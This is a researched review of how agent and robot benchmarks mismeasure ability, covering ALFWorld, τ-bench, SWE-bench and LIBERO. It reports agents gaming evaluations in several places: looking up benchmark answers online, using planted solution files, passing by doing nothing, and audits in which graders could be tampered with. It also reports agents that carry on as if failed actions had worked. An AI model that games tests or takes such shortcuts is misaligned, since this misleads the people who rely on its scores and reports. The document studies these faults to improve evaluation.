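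Shridhar and colleagues tried giving their agents a list of candidate commands. The agents quickly overfitted, without learning what objects are for or what an action requires, and solved no tasks when transferred to the three-dimensional simulator. The researchers therefore had their agent generate commands word by word, but later researchers reintroduced the list.

The list supplies vocabulary as well as facts, so simply removing it does not show whether an agent reads observations. A test has to separate the two. Without the list, all six language models that Chen and Chen tested failed every game, partly because they got names wrong. The GiGPO-trained 7B model, for example, wrote "coffee table 1" where the game required "coffeetable 1". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, from 11.48%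 with the list to 0.02% without it.

### Editing one input at a time

Chen and Chen's test protocol, LOOKOUT, keeps the list but changes its contents. One part of it uses single decisions. They took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and made an edit to each that changes what the agent should do next. They added the target object where there was none, removed it where it was present, replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", or showed a closed receptacle as open and empty. Each edit could go into the observation, the action list or both. The agent's responsiveness to an edit is

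R = σ · [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)]

Here A is the action whose correctness the edit changes, and π is the probability that the agent chooses A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if less likely. Suppose the edit adds a bowl to an empty cabinet, so A is taking the bowl. If the agent takes it in none of eight samples before the edit and in four of eight afterwards, R is 0.5. R is 1 for an agent that always follows the edit and 0 for one that ignores it.

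An agent that reads only observations should respond as strongly to an edit of the observation alone as to an edit of both the observation and the list. The same should hold for the list if the agent reads only the list. A drawback of editing only one input is that the observation and the list then contradict each other, which never happened in the agent's training.

The other part of LOOKOUT consists of complete games with one of these changes:

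- All observations are blank, but the action list is accurate.
- The action list is a decoy that offers to take the target object at every receptacle, wherever the object really is.
- Each action on an object fails with probability 0.3, leaving everything as it was, and the game replies "Nothing happens."
- The task includes a hint about where the target is, which may be true or false.

The scripts show what each change measures. With the decoy list, the Patrol that reads the list fell from 100% to 18.7% on unseen games, while the Patrol that reads observations still solved them all. With failing actions, the Patrol that reads observations fell to 33.6%. This is about the expected rate, since a task with three such actions has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of avoiding any failure. Chen and Chen then added a rule to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens." Success returned to 100%,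 with less than two extra steps per game.

### What the trained agents read

The six models were the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and four agents that other researchers had trained from them using GiGPO or two older reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table shows each model's success rate on the unseen games, in per cent. The last column shows its responsiveness to a false report of failure when the observation and the list were edited to agree.

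| Agent | Normal | Blank observations | Decoy list | Both | Failing actions | False hint | Response to reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 34.3 | 0.03 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 0.30 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 0.08 |
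| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 | 0.03 |

GiGPO-7B, the strongest agent, solved three quarters of the games without seeing any observations. When it had observations, it relied on them more than on the list, with an average responsiveness of 0.50 for edits to the observation and 0.25 for edits to the list. But it could manage with either input, and its success fell to 23.9% only when the observations were blank and the list was a decoy. The smaller GiGPO agent relied more on the list, with 0.44 for the list and 0.24 for the observation. GRPO-1.5B lost more than two thirds of its success without observations. The normal success rates do not show these differences.

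As a control, Chen and Chen also made edits that should not matter, such as reordering the objects in a list. These edits changed GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as resampling the same prompt did, so the agent was not just reacting to any change in the text.

The agents did much worse at noticing failure. When GiGPO-7B read that its last action had achieved nothing, it nearly always continued as if the action had worked. In full games, it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Even so, its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, a difference of six games. It usually went back later, when the next action it needed was not on the list, which added an average of 7.4 steps per game. It could recover this late because the games allow 50 steps and nothing else changes in the meantime.

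A false hint lowered GiGPO-7B's success rate by 26.9 percentage points. In every unseen game, the agent went first to the receptacle named in the hint. That is reasonable, since a true hint raised its success rate to 99.3%, but an agent that tracks what it has seen should lose only a step or two before searching elsewhere. The harness may be part of the cause. It shows the agent the hint at every step but only the last two observations, so the agent soon has no record that it found the receptacle empty. Chen and Chen tested each agent only with the two-step history it was trained on, so the effect of a longer history is unknown.

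### Similar failures in other experiments

Training Qwen2.5-7B on false information about ALFWorld raised its success rate almost as much as training it on true information, which suggests that success does not depend on a good model of the environment. Che and colleagues trained it to predict the next observation, rewarding one version for matching the true observation and another for matching an observation from an unrelated moment. The second version predicted correctly 27% of the time, compared with 57% for the first and 46% for the untrained model. Yet its success rate was 34.6%, compared with 37.3% for the first and 11.5% for the untrained model. Even rewards decided by a coin flip raised success to 30.4%. Much of the gain may have come from more basic skills, since the share of steps on which the model failed to carry out any action fell from 63% to below 20% in all three trained versions.

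The models in these experiments are small and old, but stronger ones are sometimes inattentive too. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted ALFWorld games, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still chose an action in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a cabinet the model had just reached with an object in hand, and 28.9% when the model had a real choice to make.

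This is a different fault from ignoring observations. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded games, attention to the current observation rose while attention to the task description fell. The models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action even when the researchers had changed the task to make that action wrong. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A training penalty for ignoring these changes raised Qwen3-8B's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 54.9% to 59.4%, a small gain given the variation between training runs.

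*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use unexpected information that would help them, by placing complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the help text stated that a certain command returned the solution to the task. This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. Some agents may have ignored the solutions deliberately, since an agent might treat using them as cheating. But when gpt-oss-120b reasoned more, its use of the Terminal-Bench file rose from 11% to 37% of runs, which suggests that it had ignored the file at least partly because it didn't reason enough about what it had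 read.

### Lack of perception or lack of practice?

Chen and Chen concede that agents may fail the altered games only because such events never occurred in training. This is especially plausible for actions that fail. The original games print "Nothing happens." when they don't accept a command, and repeating the command straight away never helps, so an agent that has learned not to repeat it has learned a correct rule about ALFWorld. LOOKOUT changes that rule without warning. This explains why GiGPO-7B rarely retries a failed action, but not why it carries on as if it were holding an object it failed to pick up.

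The objection affects some results more than others. Patrol's perfect score comes from the unmodified games and does not depend on any agent's training. Unfamiliar input would be expected to lower GiGPO-7B's score, so it cannot explain why the agent still reached 74.6% with blank observations. There is therefore strong evidence that ALFWorld scores do not demonstrate perception or state tracking. The evidence that the agents cannot track outcomes is weaker, and it comes from one run per game with models of at most seven billion parameters. Larger models, or agents trained without the action list, may behave differently.

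Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on altered games, which would help to test whether agents ignore failures because they haven't encountered them in training. If the agent still ignored failures after plenty of practice, lack of exposure couldn't be the reason. Success would be harder to interpret, because Patrol needed only one extra rule to cope with failing actions, and an agent could learn the same rule without tracking anything else. A better experiment would train the agent on failing actions and test it on another kind of change, such as objects that are no longer where it left them.

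Ordinary training may also give agents little reason to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that agents rewarded only for completing tasks explored narrowly and kept returning to familiar states in ALFWorld and two other text environments. Rewarding agents for discovering locations, objects and possible actions made them explore more widely and succeed more often at tasks, so standard training rewards cause at least some of the narrow exploration.

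## τ-bench and SWE-bench: graders that pass work the agent did not do

Patrol used a shortcut in ALFWorld, but it did put the clean bowl in the cabinet. Other benchmarks sometimes pass agents that have not done the task. The best-documented cases are τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software.

### Grading by final state

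Both benchmarks use final-state grading, which compares the environment at the end of a run with what a correct run should leave behind. In τ-bench, the environment is a company's database. The grader runs a reference series of actions on a fresh copy and checks that the result matches the agent's database. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required information. In SWE-bench, the environment is a code repository, and the grader runs tests on the code after the agent's changes.

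The older alternative is to judge what the agent says. But an agent may report a booking it never made, and judges of text also make mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes a task in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, where the correct travel time was 63 minutes and the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes". In *Veritas*, a study of programs that grade agents, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave identical answers twice to the model that grades MCP-Atlas, another benchmark. Its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

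Grading by database comparison gives the same result every time, but different behaviour can lead to the same final state. In some tasks, the correct final state is the one the agent started with.

### The refund task and the agent that does nothing

In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer. It has tools for looking up and changing reservations, and a written policy that says, for example, which tickets are refundable. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu describes a task where the customer asks for a cancellation and refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, so the database should stay unchanged. But an agent that sends an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

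In their 2025 audit, Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind. The do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 35%. A few more tasks require only that the agent's messages contain certain text from the database, so an agent that recites the whole database passes them.

A do-nothing agent passes a refusal task with probability q = 1. No agent can do better, so the ratio p/q is at most 1 and a pass cannot raise the odds that an agent understood the policy. The tasks still measure restraint, because an agent that grants the refund fails. But an agent also passes if it looks up the wrong ticket or refuses for an invented reason. The overall score also doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. A score of 35% could come almost entirely from either refusals or completed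 bookings.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity, and what a benchmark's developers should disclose. When the researchers applied it to ten benchmarks, seven failed on task validity because they contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven failed on outcome validity because their grades could be wrong. For eight of the ten, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

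The size and direction of the errors varied:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes refusal tasks | 38 too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 too high |
| WebArena, simulated websites | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
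| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The grader looks for page elements that real websites have since changed | 28 too low |

These figures are not all comparable. An agent gains 38 points on τ-bench by doing nothing, but real agents may have earned some of those points by reading the policy and refusing for the right reason, so their scores may be inflated by less than 38 points. The OSWorld figure is for one agent, UI-TARS, which scored lower than it should have because the grader relied on outdated information in 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks.

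Several audits have also found benchmarks on which agents could get full marks by tampering with the grader.

### SWE-bench: wrong patches that pass and correct ones that fail

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that passed a review for faults by software engineers in 2024.

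Tests check only particular cases. Suppose a booking program crashes when an appointment falls on 29 February. If the only new test checks that the program no longer crashes, a patch that silently moves these appointments to 1 March will pass, even though it is wrong.

Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests to find such patches. According to the checklist paper, they found that agents had passed with incorrect patches on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. The stricter tests changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on the Verified leaderboard and 41% on the Lite one. These percentages make the effect on scores look larger than it was. No agent could lose more than 5.2 percentage points on Verified, and each task there is worth 0.2 points, so one or two patches can make neighbouring agents swap places.

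A patch that passes every test may still be unacceptable to the project. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review agents' patches for 95 issues. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this does not show how many of the patches were wrong.

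SWE-bench's tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible. In one task, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

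That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed them all could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But models did pass some of them, and memory seems to be part of the reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning referred to that parameter from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of original fixes when prompted. Tests that reject most correct fixes favour an agent that remembers the original fix over one that works out its own.

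### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because only about 70% of the benchmark is sound. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, since the engineers who reviewed the tasks named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

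Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every coding leaderboard have an audit trail. It would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Researchers have repaired τ-bench in stages. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known errors in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to a subset of the other 26. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* announced a broad set of corrections to the original tasks. Even after some of these repairs, Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

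### What the logs add

A final state doesn't show how the agent produced it, so some auditors also read the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A success rate scores a wrong-card booking no lower than a run in which the agent gives up. The researchers also found that one τ-bench harness had test tasks among its worked examples, and they withdrew its results.

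Looking up an answer does not always inflate a score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, count a score as misleading only if the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens an answer file but doesn't use it fails the second or third condition. Where a comparison is possible, they measure the inflation as

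G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

One of their cases comes from AutoLab, a benchmark on which they found evidence of shortcuts in 66.7% of tasks. The agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps that puts any input in order. It was told in the task description that an optimal network with 60 comparisons was publicly documented. The agent submitted the published design and the grader gave it full marks, although the log contained no attempt by the agent to find a design itself.

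The researchers examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, but these cases are not a random sample, so the range is a poor guide to average inflation. A language model made the initial judgments, though each had to cite log entries that a later check could confirm. An engineer who needs a sorting network should use the published one, so the full mark is misleading only as evidence that the agent can discover such a network.

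### Runs that the grader never saw

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes the opposite kind of error, in which agents received no credit for work they had done. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the models scored 13 percentage points lower with Generalist. It looked as though using a general-purpose harness made agents perform much worse.

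Most of that gap came from runs that were never graded. τ-bench grades a run only if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and the leaderboard recorded those runs as failures. τ-bench graded 98% of runs with the specialised harness but only 51% of runs with Generalist.

Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded runs. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Among 27 sets of runs, 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings reversed.

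But most of the gain came from tasks in which the correct solution only reads the database, so any run that leaves it unchanged passes. On tasks that require a change, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, and all 23 runs behind that rise contained the required change. The correction therefore restored credit for real work, but it also let Generalist benefit from the do-nothing flaw, as the specialised harness already did. This makes the comparison between the two harnesses fairer, but it doesn't make the 43% a better measure of ability.

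The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning, although the old scores remain. Even a correct repair can change a ranking. When Liu applied an announced update to τ²-bench's grader to saved runs, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### Testing the grader

Developers can find many of these faults by giving the grader runs whose correctness they already know. Zhang and colleagues did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. The grader had to pass the reference solution and a correct run with an extra harmless lookup. It had to fail an empty run and any run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. The grader did all of this on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but only about half of the slightly wrong ones.

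This method finds only the kinds of error that researchers think to include. On the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Zhang and colleagues kept for their experiments, every patch they made by deleting a line from the correct fix failed the official tests. Agents' mistakes may be harder to catch, since an agent can write a complete and plausible patch that handles one case wrongly.

### Defining the task as a change of state

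A grader that checks only for the desired result can miss damage elsewhere. The checklist therefore recommends checking parts of the state that the task should not affect. It also recommends accepting every final state that a correct solution could produce.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds both ideas into its definition of a task. Each task has an initial state s₀ and a set S_G of acceptable final states. The agent succeeds if its final state s_H is in S_G, which requires it to make the requested changes and preserve relevant existing data. For the dentist task, S_G would contain one state for each free slot on Thursday afternoon. In each state, the Tuesday booking would be gone and other patients' bookings would be unchanged.

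Liang and colleagues tested 11 models on 40 tasks involving calendars, email, files and similar tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 77.1 out of 100. In 95.4% of failed runs, the agent left out a change to one of these tools, made only part of it or made it in the wrong place. Such errors are easy to miss when reading the agent's closing message.

This definition doesn't solve the refund problem. If the right response is to refuse, s₀ belongs to S_G, so an agent that does nothing succeeds. The grader needs evidence that the agent made a decision. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) requires the agent to declare a refusal and give a reason in its final message, and to leave the data unchanged. An agent that stalls until its budget runs out fails. A script that refuses every request would still pass the refusal tasks, because the grader checks only the form of the declaration. Pairing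 each refusal task with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant would expose that script.

State checks are also limited to what the environment records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a car-rental tool in the benchmark AgentDojo that repeats the end time in its confirmation but does not store it with the booking. Comparing final states therefore cannot reveal that an agent entered the wrong end time.

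### Checking the event log and the final report

Some violations are visible only in the agent's intermediate actions, or in parts of the state that the grader does not compare. In *NFTBench* (2026), where agents trade digital tokens, final-state grading accepted 63 of 3,195 runs that the full grader rejected. In 43 of these, the agent granted an approval that the task forbade. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the rankings as a result, but a customer might care a great deal about an unauthorised approval.

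An event log is useful only if it separates the agent's actions from any others. Liu found that 68% of the 2,334 public airline records on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contained the grader's reference actions, listed as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools at all, but the record listed the complete correct sequence of actions.

AGIBenchmark, by Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote the checklist), scores its checks separately. One score covers the final state, another covers process rules, and a third covers whether the evidence supports the agent's report. A fourth requires all applicable checks to succeed. The scorer takes the facts from the final state and the event log, so it can distinguish an agent that reached the right state by a forbidden operation from one that reached it properly but then made an unsupported claim.

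Its results also show why even a good grader needs tasks in which a wrong assumption makes the agent fail. In the twelve kinds of task that require a change, 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) completed 70 of 180 runs under normal conditions. When the first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous reply, they completed 67 of 180 runs if the change had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 if it had not. Agents that assume success would produce this pattern. The log supports that explanation. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the agent neither looked up the affected record successfully nor completed a related retry. This analysis came after the results were in, and each model attempted each version of a task only once. Still, a benchmark that included only the version in which the change took effect would have shown almost no drop in completed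 runs, however accurate its grader.

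## LIBERO: robot policies that repeat learned movements

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, also grades by final state. A task counts as done once conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" hold. The test scenes are nearly identical to those in the training demonstrations, so a robot can pass by repeating the movements it learned. Robots that pass more than 90% of the tests can fail all of them when two objects on the table are swapped.

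### Vision-language-action policies and the four suites

Roboticists call the model that chooses a robot's actions a policy. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then fine-tune it by imitation learning on recorded demonstrations. The policy predicts a short series of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the policy predicts the next series from new camera images. Well-known examples are OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence.

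Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Most researchers now use it more simply, training on the demonstrations and testing on the same tasks. The standard version, as *DIVA* (2026) describes it, has four suites of ten tasks:

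- Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where the scene contains two identical bowls and the instruction identifies one by its position.
- Object: pick up a named item, such as the orange juice, and put it in a basket.
- Goal: carry out one of ten different instructions in a single scene, with the same objects in the same places.
- Long: complete a task with several stages, such as putting both moka pots on the stove.

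*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Scores have little room left to rise, since one policy trained for *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 98.2%.

### How little is enough to pass

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that every LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, and the differences are hardly visible. Suppose the butter was at the back left in all 50 demonstrations. A policy could learn to reach to the back left for this task and use the cameras only to adjust its grip. A policy that looked for the butter would make the same movement, so passing the test does not show which method a policy uses.

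Jiang and colleagues tested how well a policy can do without written instructions. They trained a small network, with about 90 million parameters, that receives the images and a task number instead of the instruction. It succeeded on 99.0% of attempts in Spatial, 100% in Object, 98.8% in Goal and 92.4% in Long. The best published scores were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. The researchers tuned the network for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, which somewhat inflates its scores. On RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark with more varied scenes, the same design scored only 18.8%, compared with a best result of 79.2%.

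This network, like the fixed search order that solves ALFWorld, shows what a high score does not require. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in the original LIBERO paper, where encoding the task descriptions with a language model worked no better than encoding the task numbers.

The policies fit the narrow range that both training and test scenes come from, rather than memorising the exact test scenes. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the same generator, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point.

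### LIBERO-PRO: moving the objects

LIBERO-PRO tests policies outside that range by changing one thing at a time. It alters the objects' colour, texture or size, swaps their positions, rewords the instruction, replaces it with one for a different task, or changes the surroundings.

New colours and new wording lowered success rates only a little. When objects changed places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero on all four suites. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on Goal, but only 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long.

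Zhou and colleagues also describe individual runs. When they removed the salad dressing that a policy had to pick up, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the policy picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made almost the same movement. They conclude that the high scores come from rote memorisation.

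Some of LIBERO-PRO's results need correcting. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. Unless testers correct for this, a policy receives the old instruction and is marked as failing when it doesn't carry out the new one. In an independent run, π0.5's success rate on changed tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.26 once it received the right instruction. Another set of tests shifts the target object by a fixed distance, which makes some tasks impossible. A 35 cm shift along one axis puts the object out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. Neither fault affects the main position test, in which the instruction stays the same.

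The average over all the changes is also misleading. OpenVLA solves none of the tasks with moved objects, but it still scores 0.52 overall because it does well wherever the old movement still works.

Jiang and colleagues object that the changed scenes lie outside the training data, so a fall in score may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. The distinction matters for explaining the fall, but in either case the original score was not evidence that the policy could find an object. They also ran a test that avoids this objection, using another benchmark, CALVIN, in which coloured blocks start in many positions during training but in fixed ones during the test. When they drew the test positions from the training range, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five, down from 4.17.

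### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on a broader set of changes. The table shows the average fall in success for each, calculated from the paper's results.

| What changes | Average fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Position, angle or field of view of the main camera | 62 |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 60 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 |
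| Layout (extra objects, or the target in a new place) | 30 |
| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Textures of the table and background | 23 |

The two largest falls are not clear evidence of replayed movements. If the camera never moves during training, a policy can learn which reach goes with which spot in the image. That link no longer holds when the camera moves, even if the policy still recognises every object. The layout results are stronger evidence, because extra objects made little difference to five of the policies but moving the target sharply lowered their success.

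Fei and colleagues also blacked out the camera images. Success fell to almost zero when both cameras were blacked out, so these policies do not simply repeat fixed movements. When only the main camera was blacked out, three policies still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time, because a camera on the wrist showed what was in front of the gripper.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since then, but LIBERO scores do not predict them well. One policy from Yu and colleagues scored 98.2% on LIBERO but 64.5% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus. Another of their policies scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on the same sample.

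### Success without an instruction

A policy that still succeeds after a change of wording may have understood the new sentence, or it may not have needed a sentence at all. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the second possibility by removing the instruction. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
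|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, whereas in the other suites a policy can usually identify the task from the arrangement of objects. A policy that always carried out the same task in Goal would be right one time in ten, which is about how often both policies succeeded.

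Success without an instruction is therefore mainly a fault of the test, and doesn't prove that a policy would ignore an instruction that contradicted what the scene suggested. To test this, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which gives new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 0.4% of attempts and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. On one group of these tasks, removing the object that belonged to the old task doubled the average success of three policies, from 20% to 40%, so the policies had some ability to do the new tasks but had been moving toward the familiar object instead.

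### What sets off the familiar movement

Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the scene. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that the instruction can also trigger them. They altered scenes or instructions in 381 runs of π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of the runs, the robot followed a movement familiar from training, either for the original task or for another one. In 27%, it did what the change required or came close, and in 4% it made no coherent movement.

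The robot used vision to adjust its familiar movements, but not to choose which one to make. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the wrong object, which was now roughly where the named object used to be.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two triggers, the scene and the instruction. For example, a policy is shown a scene from the butter task that also contains milk, and is asked for the milk. A policy that relies on the scene goes to the butter, while one that relies on the instruction goes to where the milk stood in the milk task's demonstrations. Only a policy that connects the word with the image goes to the milk itself. Of the six policies tested, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the milk's old location.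 The LIBERO-CF results for π0.5 were different, perhaps because many of that benchmark's instructions name objects the policy had never handled, so it had learned no location for them.

π0.5's errors are odd because the policy does locate the object. The researchers looked at attention, the mechanism by which one part of a network's input draws on another. After they moved an object, the attention from its name shifted to its new position in the image. The arm still usually went to the old one.

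They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the movement. One goes through the image, where the name picks out an object, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the movement. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 was already using what it saw, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary LIBERO tests can't reveal the conflict.

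Zhang and colleagues turned this into a repair that needs no further training. π0.5 produces a movement by correcting random numbers step by step. At each step, the repair replaces the correction v with

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in v due to the route through the image, and v_d is the change due to the direct route. The repair raised success on Object tasks with exchanged positions from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. A policy that could only replay movements would not have gained this much. The repair did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name hardly directed attention to the right bottle.

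### Training on random placements

Another remedy is to remove the regularity from the training data. Singh and Kanjilal trained their policy, RageVLA, on about 133,000 simulated demonstrations adapted from LIBERO's human ones. In most of them, every object has a random position and angle. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks into other scenes and reworded the instructions. A separate vision module gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions, with a typical error of less than 3 mm.

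RageVLA, which has 0.21 billion parameters, scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier policy. With exchanged positions, RageVLA averaged 0.59 and π0.5 averaged 0.21. On changed tasks, when both received the correct instruction, RageVLA averaged 0.52 and π0.5 averaged 0.26.

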